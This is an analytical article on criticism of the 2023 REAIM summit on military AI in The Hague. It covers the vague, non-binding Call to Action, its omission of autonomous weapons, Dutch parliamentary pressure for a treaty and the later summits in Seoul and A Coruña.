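# Criticism of Wopke Hoekstra's 2023 summit on military AI as too weak on autonomous weapons

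## The summit, its Call to Action and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

The Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) was the first international summit on the military use of artificial intelligence. Wopke Hoekstra, then foreign minister of the Netherlands, hosted it in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. It ended with a non-binding, 25-point Call to Action that 57 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed. Hoekstra presented it as the start of a long process. Campaigners, scholars and some members of the Dutch parliament thought it too weak, mainly because it did nothing about autonomous weapons. States had been holding talks on these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty.

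### Autonomous weapons and military AI

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human intervention. One example is the Israeli Harpy. Its crew launches it towards an area, where it circles until it detects an enemy radar signal and then dives onto the source. People decide to launch it and what sort of object it should hit, but nobody picks the particular radar. The MQ-9 Reaper, a large American drone often mistaken for a "killer robot" in public debate, doesn't fit this definition because its crew controls it remotely and can step in at any moment.

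The United States, with British support, proposed a similar definition at the UN talks, covering weapons that "once activated, can identify, select, and engage targets" with lethal force. Article 36 (2023), a British organisation that works on weapons policy, considers the word "lethal" unhelpful in this definition. It also explains that the risk arises because a machine has no concept of a tank or a soldier. The machine instead compares sensor readings with a "target profile", an encoded approximation of the human concept, and some things that nobody meant to attack will also fit the profile.

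Much of the argument depends on what counts as a "fully" autonomous weapon. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022) is a joint report by two standing bodies that advise the Dutch government, the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and the Advisory Committee on Public International Law (CAVV). It defines a weapon as fully autonomous if it selects and attacks specific targets with no human involvement, and as semi-autonomous if some human control remains. The report borrows a scale of five levels. At the first level, a human selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, the system suggests targets and a human chooses among them. At the third, the system chooses a target and a human must approve it. At the fourth, the system chooses and attacks while a human watches and can call the attack off. Only the fifth level counts as fully autonomous, with the system selecting and attacking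 targets based on goals that people set beforehand, without further human involvement. Even experts find this line hard to draw. The report lists the Harpy as semi-autonomous, on the ground that such weapons cannot rewrite their own programmed criteria, although a Harpy in flight seems to fit the fifth level.

Many states and campaigners want meaningful human control over any use of force, but the meaning of the term is disputed. For AIV and CAVV, it means that the people who decide to use a weapon have sufficient and effective control over it, and understand the information and the situation well enough to judge whether the attack is lawful. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, refrain from attacks whose civilian harm would be excessive for the military gain, and take precautions to spare civilians.

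The summit was about military AI and the UN talks were about autonomy in weapons, two subjects that only partly overlap. In a letter to parliament three weeks before the summit, the Dutch government's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023), Hoekstra and the defence minister, Kajsa Ollongren, wrote that AI would be decisive for data analysis, decision support, intelligence and surveillance. Armies also want it for logistics. None of these uses requires software to fire a weapon, though its analysis or recommendation may well lead a commander to do so. An autonomous weapon, meanwhile, can be a simple machine that acts on its own by carrying out built-in commands.

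### The UN talks in early 2023

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon. States began to discuss autonomous weapons there in 2014, and since 2017 they have done so in a Group of Governmental Experts, which meets a few times a year. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. In 2019 states agreed on eleven guiding principles, the group's most tangible result, but these have no legal force.

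The group's task was to discuss autonomous weapons and recommend a framework for them. It had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, although Dutch ministers sometimes called its talks "negotiations". States disagreed about whether the outcome should be a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it. In 2021 the group's Belgian chair tried to set that question aside so that states could make progress on substance, particularly human control. The CCW's review conference that December only extended the discussions, and by February 2023 states had still not opened formal negotiations.

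In a letter that parliament filed with the defence budget, *Vaststelling van de begrotingsstaten van het Ministerie van Defensie (X)* (2022), the Dutch cabinet sorted states' positions in June 2022 roughly into four camps. The first thought existing law was sufficient and wanted no further measures. The second wanted to clarify existing law but was not ready to accept a ban. The third wanted to prohibit some autonomous weapons, such as fully autonomous ones, and attach obligations to the rest. The fourth wanted a new ban on many autonomous weapons. States had agreed that human judgement must remain in the use of force, but not on how to define an autonomous weapon or distinguish full from partial autonomy. They also disagreed on the phrase "meaningful human control", with some preferring "appropriate" or "sufficient" control.

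Because of the CCW's consensus rule, some states and campaigners had begun to look for another forum, as earlier campaigns had done for landmines and cluster munitions. The Dutch cabinet preferred to stay with the CCW because all the states that mattered most for autonomous weapons took part in it.

### The Dutch position before the summit

The Netherlands had long wanted only to clarify existing law on autonomous weapons. In June 2021 the cabinet answered a proposal by Salima Belhaj, a member of parliament for the liberal party D66, for a treaty that would ban fully autonomous weapons and guarantee human control over the others. The Dutch government's answer, *Initiatiefnota van het lid Belhaj over Autonome Wapensystemen* (2021), placed the country alongside the United States, the United Kingdom and Sweden, which held that existing law was enough for the time being and needed only guidance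 and interpretation. The cabinet was not yet seeking a new international ban, although the defence minister of the day told parliament that it rejected the development and use of fully autonomous weapons in advance (Kamp, 2021, *Vragen van het lid Boswijk (CDA) aan de Minister van Defensie*).

The two advisory councils changed that by recommending that the government actively pursue a ban on fully autonomous weapons through an additional protocol to the CCW. They also recommended that the Netherlands press for regulation of semi-autonomous weapons and invest in them. They reasoned that a weapon without human control cannot itself apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution, so existing law already forbids its use, and that a protocol would make the prohibition explicit. On 17 June 2022 Hoekstra and Ollongren replied that the cabinet fully accepted the recommendation of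 a ban.

In the same letter, the Dutch government warned against defining the banned weapons so broadly that the ban would cover the Goalkeeper, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, or the Patriot air defence system. Too narrow a definition, it said, would leave the ban with little effect. The government also declined to adopt a specific definition of meaningful human control, because a ship defending itself against a missile on the open sea needs a different degree of control from troops in a chaotic fight in a crowded town. In its conclusion, it described the weapons to be banned as those that cannot be used in line with international law.

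That became the standard wording. After the summit, Alexander Hammelburg of D66 asked the two ministers several times about a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In *Vragen van het lid Hammelburg (D66) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken*, Hoekstra and Ollongren (2023) replied each time that they wanted to ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with international law, and regulate the others. If the councils were right about the law, a ban on those weapons would cover much the same weapons as a ban on fully autonomous ones. But a government that believes its own fully autonomous weapon can be used lawfully would not have to give it up under the ministers' wording.

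### Two days in The Hague

The Dutch ministries of foreign affairs and defence organised the summit, with South Korea as co-host. Its official aims, according to the Dutch government's *About REAIM 2023*, were to put responsible military AI higher on the political agenda, to mobilise a wide range of participants for concrete next steps and to spread knowledge; they did not include an agreement on weapons.

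According to the Dutch ministers' report to parliament of 23 June 2023, *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie*, about 2,000 people from more than 100 countries took part in the summit, and 80 countries sent delegations. The ministers favoured what they called a multistakeholder approach, in which companies, universities and civil society groups join states in the talks, because most AI development happens outside the armed forces. Outside organisations ran most of the more than 45 parallel sessions. The programme covered autonomous weapons, drone swarms, biased data and the use of AI in nuclear command. Governments met separately in a closed roundtable on the second day, to which many countries sent ministers, according to *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, a scholarly account published by Just Security the month after the summit. The United States also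 presented its own declaration at the summit, with twelve guidelines for military AI.

The organisers did not invite Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, and Ukraine did not attend either, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. Russia's absence made agreement easier to reach than in the CCW, where Russia can withhold its consent. It also meant that any outcome of the summit would lack the support of a major military power.

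The summit also had an exhibition, the "Responsible Innovation Hub", where companies and research institutes demonstrated military applications of AI and their own methods of responsible design. A press photographer photographed a robotic dog there.

Hoekstra opened the summit on Wednesday with three sentences written by ChatGPT, which called for international guidelines and quick action. Hoekstra (2023) then said that states must agree on what AI is and who is responsible for what it does before they could set common standards. He said that the bans on expanding bullets and on chemical and biological weapons had come only after people had been harmed, but that this time the world could act beforehand. He compared the task to the work of the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907. In his closing speech on Thursday, however, Hoekstra (2023) said that the summit's efforts differed from traditional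 arms control and that AI was "much more about risk management". He called the conference "only the starting point of a long process".

At the end of the summit, Hoekstra announced a Global Commission as a follow-up. In the summit's official announcement, the Dutch government tasked it with raising awareness, clarifying how to define military AI, working out how states and companies could develop and use it responsibly, and setting out the conditions for effective governance. The commission was only a plan at that point, and four months later the Netherlands and South Korea were still discussing its members and exact assignment. South Korea also offered to host the next summit.

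### The Call to Action and its endorsers

The Dutch government's *REAIM Call to Action*, which governments endorsed, is four pages long. It opens with a short preamble on the promise and risks of AI, followed by sixteen points that mostly acknowledge, recognise or stress something, such as that nobody can foresee all the consequences of military AI or that humans should remain responsible for decisions. The last nine points are under the heading "Our call to action". They invite states to build knowledge and write national strategies, researchers to study the effects of military AI and propose solutions, and companies to promote responsible use and share good practice. The final point invites everyone else to join.

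The Call to Action had 57 endorsers, including Palestine, according to the government's own list, Dutch government (2023). Just Security also counted 57, but some news reports gave a higher figure. That figure probably came from Hoekstra, who spoke on stage of "more than 60 countries". Reuters reported the same, and the South China Morning Post printed it, while DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) gave 60. Subtraction also gives 60, since 80 delegations came and, as Courthouse News reported, twenty of the countries present had not signed by Thursday. The ministers' descriptions to parliament, "almost 60" in April and "more than 50" in June, both fit a list of 57. Officials had already used the second phrase in an internal note, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Resultaten REAIM en afronding Motie Koopmans* (2023).

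Four of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council endorsed the Call to Action, all except Russia, and the ministers emphasized that both the United States and China had done so. India, Brazil and South Africa attended the summit but did not endorse the text. Austria, one of the most persistent advocates of a ban on autonomous weapons, and Israel, which makes the Harpy, did not endorse it either.

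Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the commitments weak, and others soon criticised them too. The critics said the text was too vague to guide anyone and left out weapons altogether. They also said that it was not binding, so a government could endorse it and change nothing, and that the summit drew attention and diplomatic effort away from a UN treaty on autonomous weapons.

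## The charge that the text was vague and left out weapons

Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023), published within a week of the summit, was one of the earliest criticisms of the wording. The campaign wrote that the Call to Action and the American declaration launched beside it offered "vague and incoherent visions" of responsible military AI, with no clarity about the rules or limits needed. The technology site Gizmodo misquoted the phrase as "vague and incorrect vision", which changes its meaning. Most of the statement, though, is about the American text. Nearly all the specific objections refer to that text alone, as does the remark that the commitments were "among the weakest" any state had proposed at the UN.

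The American document, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, was also non-binding. Bonnie Jenkins, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, presented it on the summit's last day. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists its twelve guidelines. Under these, governments should carry out legal reviews, test systems rigorously and have senior officials oversee "high-consequence applications", including weapons. Personnel should exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and humans should keep control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. Engineers should build in a way to switch off a deployed system that misbehaves.

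Stop Killer Robots objected that the declaration did not ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control or weapons that target people, and that it did not specify what limits on time or area a weapon needs. The campaign also considered the declaration a step backwards for the United States, which had joined five allies in a UN proposal recognising that some autonomous weapons must be prohibited and others regulated. The campaign gave few reasons for its criticism of the Call to Action itself.

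Safe Ground, an Australian human rights organisation, pointed out that the Call to Action did not mention autonomous weapons, or any prohibitions or obligations concerning them. It thought the summit had "missed an opportunity" to discuss these weapons adequately, according to Gizmodo's *Australian rights group calls the summit a ‘missed opportunity’* (2023).

Teeratanabodee (2023), an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, gave a fuller critique in *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain*. Teeratanabodee found no concrete plans in the document. Governments could have promised to draw up national roadmaps, for instance, and the second summit could then have checked their progress. Teeratanabodee also argued that rules for killer robots should differ from rules for logistics software, but the text did not distinguish between kinds of military AI.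 Companies and non-governmental organisations had taken no part in the drafting. Teeratanabodee still praised the effort, and wrote that the paper was meant to help the next summit, not to criticise REAIM.

Opinio Juris' *‘Responsible AI’ in the Military Domain* (2023), which grew out of a panel at the summit, traced the vagueness to the word "responsible". Everyone there agreed that armed forces should use AI responsibly, but not on what that meant, so each state could decide for itself. Petter Bedoire, chief technology officer of the Swedish arms manufacturer Saab, also said at a plenary session that governments should give more guidance on responsibility because international humanitarian law "is not precise enough".

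### The wording of the 25 points

Safe Ground was right about the words. "Weapon", "autonomous", "lethal", "ban", "treaty" and "human control" appear nowhere in the Dutch government's text, including the preamble. "Humanitarian law" is also missing, which is more surprising because the Dutch government had told parliament in January that it wanted the summit to set safeguards for that body of law. The endorsers refer only to international law in general. The preamble lists unintended escalation among the world's concerns about military AI, but none of the 25 points mentions it.

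The endorsers clearly promise something about their own future conduct in only three points. Two of those promises are to keep talking: in point 11 they "strive to continue to engage" with companies and others, and in point 17 they are "committed to continuing the global dialogue". The third, in point 6, is the only one that concerns what armed forces do. There the endorsers promise only effort, as they "will work to ensure" that people still answer for the decisions they take with the help of AI.

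In seven of the last nine points, the endorsers invite, encourage or call on someone to act; in the other two, they welcome initiatives and support research. According to the Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, signatories "committed to" developing and using military AI in accordance with their international legal obligations, but in the text they "stress the paramount importance" of such use.

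Point 8, one of the few places where the text weighs one danger against another, warns that armies may be at a military disadvantage if they adopt AI too late and may cause inadvertent harm if they adopt it too early, without enough research and testing. Its remedy is to exchange more "lessons learnt". The warning is sensible, but it doesn't indicate how much testing is enough, and governments could quote it to justify either haste or caution.

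In point 19, the endorsers invite states to develop "national frameworks, strategies and principles" on responsible military AI. A government could accept this invitation by writing down its existing practices. The complaint in Opinio Juris about self-defined responsibility closely fits this point.

Some of the criticism goes too far. Teeratanabodee faulted the document for not considering the diversity of military AI, but in point 7 the endorsers recognise a need to assess the risks of different applications in different military contexts. They don't go on to assess them. Two other points come close to real standards, because an official could turn either into a training course or a purchasing rule. Under point 10, those who build AI systems should collect and use data lawfully, with proper quality control from the design phase. Under point 13, soldiers who use AI should "sufficiently understand"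 its characteristics and the possible consequences of its limitations, including biased data.

### A drone that selects a person

To illustrate the gap, suppose a platoon commander sends a small armed drone over a village. Its software compares camera and heat images with a target profile of an armed man. The drone then dives onto the first person who matches, without anyone approving the strike.

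Point 6 would require the commander's government to work to keep humans responsible for "decisions", but the text doesn't specify which ones. The commander decided to launch the drone, but nobody decided to kill that particular person. A defence ministry could therefore name the commander as the responsible officer and reasonably consider point 6 satisfied, even if the commander could not have foreseen whom the drone would hit.

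Point 12 looks more promising because the endorsers reiterate the importance of "appropriate safeguards and human oversight". A soldier watching the drone's video with a finger on an abort button would surely count as oversight, but a ministry might argue that a review of the drone's software months earlier counted too. The sentence ends with the phrase "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". This could mean that designers must add safeguards because tired, hurried people supervise poorly, or that supervision may be lighter where a person would be too slow. Courthouse News read it as a caveat and likened it to a remark at the summit by Jörg Vollmer, a retired German general, who said that a human always has to make the decision but that "there are exceptions".

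Point 13 would probably do more to protect the villagers. A commander who understood the drone would know, for example, that its developers had trained it on few images of farmers and that it might mistake a hoe for a rifle. None of the 25 points rules out the launch, though international humanitarian law would still forbid an attack that failed to distinguish civilians from fighters, with or without the Call to Action.

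The treaty that campaigners want would make the drone illegal. Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* proposes two bans. The first covers autonomous weapons that do not allow for meaningful human control, such as those whose users cannot limit where or how long they operate. The second covers all autonomous weapons that target people, "even when used with human control", on the grounds that a machine that processes people through sensors reduces them to objects. The commander's drone falls under the second ban no matter how well the commander understands it or how small an area it flies in.

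A weapon that targets enemy radars instead of people, such as the Harpy, might be allowed under certain conditions. Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) requires that users understand how the system works and where they are sending it, and that they can limit its operation in time and space. They must also be able to anticipate the effects of an attack and explain them afterwards, which is a much more demanding standard of responsibility than recording an officer's name.

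PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that helped found the campaign, adds limits on the types of target and on the delay between a person's legal assessment and the strike in its brief *Waarom een verdrag voor autonome wapens noodzakelijk is*. PAX accepts, as the Dutch cabinet did, that the control needed depends on the setting. It would ban weapons that can use machine learning to change their own critical parameters during an operation.

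The campaigners' proposal is also vague in places. It sets no maximum number of hours or square kilometres, and it relies on "sufficient" understanding much as point 13 does, so negotiators would still have a good deal to settle. But the charge that the Call to Action is vague is fair, at least for this weapon, because a military lawyer could tell from the proposal that the drone over the village is forbidden and could not tell from the Call to Action whether it is acceptable.

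### The replies

The Dutch ministers replied in a June 2023 letter that military AI is about much more than weapons. The American declaration is similarly broad. Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that its term "military AI capabilities" includes payroll and recruitment systems. The campaigners' own evidence supports the ministers here, because a text confined to autonomous weapons would not have covered the decision-support systems that Israel reportedly used in Gaza. Stop Killer Robots warned about these systems in 2024, while acknowledging that they were not autonomous weapons.

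This justifies including other uses of AI, but not leaving weapons out. The American declaration covered military AI as a whole and still named weapon systems.

In *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit Ministerial Round Table*, Hoekstra (2023) recalled that states had banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before anyone deployed them. He argued that AI called for a different approach because it was "no more than a code" that was neither good nor evil. That is true of AI in general, but an autonomous weapon is a weapon, as a blinding laser is, and states could prohibit some kinds of it without prohibiting code.

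A better defence is that precise wording was hard to agree on. States had no common definition of an autonomous weapon in 2023. They still had none when SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, described the UN talks in its 2026 yearbook, and were even debating whether the word "lethal" belonged in the description. A two-day summit in The Hague would not have settled that. The endorsers could, however, have mentioned weapons without defining them, as the Americans did.

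The Dutch might have lost some endorsements if their text had been more specific. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published in late October by the American Society of International Law, reported that no endorsers of the American text had yet been announced. The United States named 32 endorsing states on 1 November, and the number reached 47 later that month, according to *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023). By then the drafters had removed the sentence on nuclear weapons and the phrase about human judgement, as the revised text in Steene and Jenks shows. They had kept the references to weapon systems, so naming weapons was not enough to put off those 47 governments.

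A stronger text may have made it harder to keep China's support. At the next REAIM summit, in Seoul in 2024, governments adopted a text that called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and China did not sign it, according to SpaceWar's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024). That doesn't establish that the nuclear sentence was the reason, but it makes the Dutch caution easier to understand.

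Safe Ground's complaint about the discussions is weaker than its complaint about the text. Autonomous weapons were on the programme, and Just Security reported that speakers in the open sessions presented the positions of the International Committee of the Red Cross and Amnesty International on them. Agnès Callamard, Amnesty's secretary general, called at the summit for binding rules, and the AI scientist Stuart Russell said that states must prohibit certain systems. Although governments left meaningful human control out of their text, Just Security reported that the most discussed topic at the summit was how people and machines work together and what such control requires.

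The remaining dispute is over who shaped the text. The Dutch government told parliament that it had based the Call to Action on eighteen months of consultations with a group of states from all regions, and that the text also "reflects" talks with companies, academics and civil society. According to Teeratanabodee, these non-state groups took no part in discussing or drafting it. Both accounts can largely be true, because officials can consult such groups and then write the text without them. Just Security similarly describes the preparation as regional consultations with states, exchanges with industry and a workshop for experts.

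The ministers did not claim that any outside group had helped to write the text or had commented on a draft. Stop Killer Robots complained that the organisers released the Call to Action only at the closing ceremony, alongside the American declaration, which left participants no chance to engage with either. Teeratanabodee's criticism of the drafting therefore stands, and it is awkward for a document whose endorsers repeatedly ask for companies, universities and civil society to be involved. Teeratanabodee suggested that the next summit let these groups help write the text.

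## The charge that it bound nobody, and Hoekstra's case for going step by step

Even a precise Call to Action would have left governments free to ignore it. Callamard and Russell had asked for binding rules and prohibitions at the summit, and several Dutch members of parliament had been pressing Hoekstra for a treaty since the autumn. The Dutch government never claimed that the text was binding, but argued that binding rules could only come later and that the summit was a step towards them. When Hoekstra announced the summit in September 2022, the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands to host international summit on artificial intelligence* (2022) described its aim as an agenda that would "ultimately lead to international agreements".

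### The requests for a treaty

Two weeks later, on 5 October, Hoekstra and Ollongren debated autonomous weapons with four members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022), Jasper van Dijk of the Socialist Party asked whether Hoekstra could put autonomous weapons on the summit's agenda and start work there on "a nice treaty". Belhaj of D66 urged him not to miss the chance. She also wanted the Netherlands to begin a parallel process with willing countries, because countries had talked for years in the CCW without deciding anything.

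Hoekstra replied that some members seemed to expect the summit to half solve the problem, and that it would not come even a tiny bit close. He hoped for a few follow-up steps. When Van Dijk asked what parliament could hold him to, and by when, Hoekstra called the question "life-threatening" and gave no date. He cited the summit itself as evidence of commitment, since the Netherlands organised only about one international conference a year and had chosen this subject for the next.

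On 22 December, Van Dijk and Hammelburg introduced a motion asking the government to work for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, outside the CCW if necessary. Hoekstra advised against it. The Tweede Kamer's *Autonome wapens* records him saying that banning "all" autonomous weapons was unwise and, for the moment, not feasible. But the motion covered only fully autonomous weapons, and he had accepted a ban on those six months earlier. The new element was the option of working outside the CCW. The house rejected the motion the same day. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Autonome wapens* (2022) lists D66, a member of the governing coalition, among the supporters, along with most of the left and a few parties on the right.

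After the summit, Hammelburg made a smaller demand. On 20 February 2023 he asked why the ministers had not sought a political commitment to a ban from the participating countries, which would not have required a treaty. In their answer of 11 April, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2023), the ministers said they had chosen a "broad and inclusive approach" that would in time contribute to stronger regulation. They also explained why a treaty without the military powers might not work. That is an argument against a treaty outside the CCW, but it doesn't explain why governments in The Hague could not have made a voluntary promise about weapons, as the United States did there in its own declaration.

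### The government's argument

The ministers never set out their whole case in one place. The debate, the written answers and the letters to parliament together give an argument with four premises:

1. Rules on autonomous weapons work only if nearly all military powers accept them and others can check that they comply.
2. Those powers all belong to the CCW, and few states support negotiations outside it.
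3. States agree neither on definitions nor on whether they need a ban.
4. A broad dialogue that includes the United States and China prepares the ground for later rules.

The government concluded that the Netherlands should seek a ban inside the CCW and use REAIM to involve more countries in the discussion, rather than write a treaty with a small group.

### Whether a treaty needs nearly everyone

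In the October debate, Hoekstra said a ban made sense only if virtually everyone in the world endorsed it and if it was verifiable and enforceable in practice. Without agreements on enforcement, he said, "you have nothing". Officials at the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs were less strict in an internal note of 21 April 2023. They wrote that binding agreements on autonomous weapons and other military AI make sense only if "enough" countries support them, but gave no number. A treaty joined by a hundred states but not Russia might therefore meet the officials' condition, but it would not meet Hoekstra's.

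PAX had already argued against this requirement in its brief, written before the CCW's December 2021 review conference. Landmines and cluster munitions do not distinguish between civilians and fighters, so in PAX's view existing law should have ruled them out, yet armies used them on a huge scale for decades. Groups of willing states then negotiated treaties against them outside the CCW. PAX wrote that other states often join such treaties later and that the treaties influence even states that stay out. The Netherlands had reservations about these developments at first but ended up supporting them wholeheartedly.

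The precedents are encouraging about establishing norms, but less so about getting the great powers to join. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. In 2025 five European states that border Russia, including Poland and Finland, gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty.

Derk Boswijk, a Christian Democrat like Hoekstra, had raised a similar worry in the October debate. He recalled the INF treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. It collapsed, he said, because one of the countries did not keep to it. He warned that if a rival walked out of a treaty on autonomous weapons while the Dutch were being "more Catholic than the pope", the consequences could be disastrous, more so than with mines or cluster bombs. He would sign a treaty only together with the rest of NATO.

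The INF treaty is an awkward example for the government, however, because it met Hoekstra's two conditions and still failed, though only after three decades. It included both powers whose missiles it covered, and for years their inspectors visited each other's missile sites.

Peter Valstar of the conservative-liberal VVD cared most about verification. He saw little point in accepting restrictions without knowing whether others would follow them, and he wanted any agreement to include checks that possible adversaries would submit to. He also objected to banning weapons out of a sense of moral superiority and then expecting the Americans to defend the Netherlands with them. PAX thought a treaty could create its own means of verification, such as a group of international experts. It pointed to the chemical weapons convention, which controls the military use of substances without unduly restricting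 civilian use.

Ollongren's remarks in the debate suggest that autonomous weapons would be harder to check than chemical weapons, where inspectors can test for a substance. She explained that the crew of a Goalkeeper decides where to point the gun and whether it may react automatically. An inspector could examine the gun in port and still not know which setting the crew would choose in a war. Valstar's objection is therefore serious, but it would also count against much of the existing law of war, which armies are supposed to follow without inspectors.

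### The comparison with blinding lasers

Hoekstra's own example of success was the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, although it has no verification system. He told the ministers' round table that the weapons "never saw the light of day" and that governments now stood "at a similar moment" with AI.

His reason for treating AI differently, that code is neither good nor evil, applies to lasers too. Armies use them to measure distances and guide bombs, and surgeons operate with them. The 1995 protocol left those uses alone and banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently.

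Hoekstra could have given better reasons for expecting slower progress. No army depended on blinding lasers in 1995, whereas navies already rely on guns that can fire automatically. Ollongren told parliament that stopping hypersonic missiles requires partly autonomous systems, because others react too slowly. Negotiators would have to decide which weapons to prohibit from a range that their own armed forces find useful. The technology's development is also hard to foresee. Hoekstra said in October that it was harder to predict where it would end than it had been with nuclear weapons.

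### The veto and the missing definitions

The laser protocol is part of the CCW, which lends some support to the government's choice of forum because states there once agreed by consensus to ban a weapon in advance. The ministers also told Hammelburg that support for negotiations elsewhere was limited, and they doubted that a new treaty or protocol without the major military powers could be effective.

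Van Dijk had pointed out in October that Russia could simply refuse. Belhaj said that she would have agreed with Hoekstra if nobody had tried the CCW yet, but that years of talks had shown it to be ineffective. PAX also preferred to include as many states as possible, unless this meant no treaty or a very low standard. It named both the United States and Russia among the powers that had delayed or blocked concrete steps.

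If no rule can work without the major powers, then each of them has a veto in any forum, and moving the talks out of the CCW changes little. This is the most persuasive part of Hoekstra's position. The limited support for other talks is a weaker argument, because the Netherlands helped keep support low by waiting for a large group to form before joining.

The ministers also reminded Hammelburg of the disagreements over definitions and the need for a ban. PAX had written that negotiators often settle definitions only at the end and can begin with a working definition, such as the one used by the International Committee of the Red Cross. Valstar, by contrast, asked the cabinet not to endorse a ban until it was clear which weapons might fall under it, and mentioned defences against hypersonic missiles and underwater drones that protect infrastructure on the seabed.

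Valstar's question is reasonable, but a government can enter negotiations without knowing the answer and still refuse to sign at the end, so missing definitions are a poor reason not to start. The disagreement over whether to have a ban at all is more serious, because careful drafting cannot resolve it unless some governments change their minds. A dialogue like REAIM might conceivably help change minds in Washington or Beijing, but it is unlikely to in Moscow, because the organisers had not invited Russia.

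### The motion that the summit was supposed to carry out

In a letter of 23 June 2023, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2023), the ministers also wrote that the REAIM summit had carried out a request from parliament, made in a motion that Sven Koopmans of the VVD introduced in April 2019. The title of their officials' internal note referred to the "completion" of the motion.

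Parliament had asked for more than a summit, though. In *Motie van het lid Koopmans c.s*, Koopmans, Van Helvert and colleagues (2019) called on the government to work with like-minded countries towards a "treaty or other binding international regulation" to control the production, deployment, spread and use of new potential weapons of mass destruction. They wanted it to be as widely supported and far-reaching as possible. They introduced the motion in a debate on the American and Russian withdrawal from the INF treaty, a treaty that Boswijk later held up as a warning. PAX wrote that the house had adopted the motion almost unanimously.

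The motion's wording gave the government some room. The government was to act "practically and realistically", which could justify a slow start, and the motion concerned weapons capable of mass killing, without naming autonomous weapons. But the government itself chose to carry out the motion through military AI, and a non-binding text can at most be a beginning, so the ministers could fairly have claimed only to have started on what parliament wanted.

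Later ministers described the request more modestly. In the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken* (15 December 2025), they wrote that the Netherlands had started an international dialogue on military AI "at the request of the House", citing the Koopmans motion in a footnote. By then parliament had lowered its own demands. In December 2024 it adopted a motion asking the government to keep a leading role in the dialogue and to arrive at international norms "if possible".

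### What became of the dialogue

In their June 2023 letter, Hoekstra and Ollongren called a broad dialogue "essential" for effective regulation later, and considered the dialogue launched because the Call to Action had wide support. Two more summits have since tested that expectation.

In September 2024, 61 countries endorsed the Blueprint for Action in Seoul, according to the Dutch letter of December 2025. The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 states that attended, 40 had endorsed its Pathways to Action when RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) appeared three weeks later. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' later list, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has 45 names, including Austria and Ukraine, which had not endorsed the text in The Hague.

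| Summit | Text | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | 57 | yes | yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | yes | no |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | no | no |

The guidance did become more concrete. The REAIM governments' Pathways to Action mentions international humanitarian law and weapons, which the Call to Action does not. It invites states to review the legality of weapons that use AI, keep records that let investigators reconstruct what happened, and link each system to the uses developers have tested it for. It also says that software that advises commanders should support human judgement, not replace it. But all of this is still an invitation to "all stakeholders, as applicable", and the measures for building trust between states are explicitly voluntary.

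The Global Commission that Hoekstra had announced in The Hague was more ambitious. In its September 2025 report, it recommended a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. As RSIS points out, governments left this out of the A Coruña text, along with the commission's proposals for a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts. RSIS was not surprised, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals.

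The dialogue produced better advice but did not bring the United States or China closer to binding rules. It may not have driven them away either. RSIS blames a loss of momentum after the third summit was delayed from 2025 to 2026, worse relations between China and the United States, and disputes between the United States and Europe over issues such as Greenland. Campaigners cannot show that treaty talks with the same governments would have gone better in those years.

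The Dutch defence minister was more optimistic about REAIM's prospects. In *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM*, Brekelmans (2026) told the governments in A Coruña that it was "alive, growing stronger, and here to stay". As evidence, he cited the "over 50 countries" that had endorsed the text in The Hague, the "more than 90 participants" in Seoul, and the UN resolutions on military AI that followed. But the first figure counts endorsers and the second counts participants, so the difference between them does not show growth. Attendance barely changed over the three summits, from 80 delegations in The Hague to 85 states in A Coruña, and the number of endorsers fell after Seoul. Brekelmans had also told parliament, in the letter of December 2025 that he co-signed, that diverging geopolitical interests limited the prospects for international norms.

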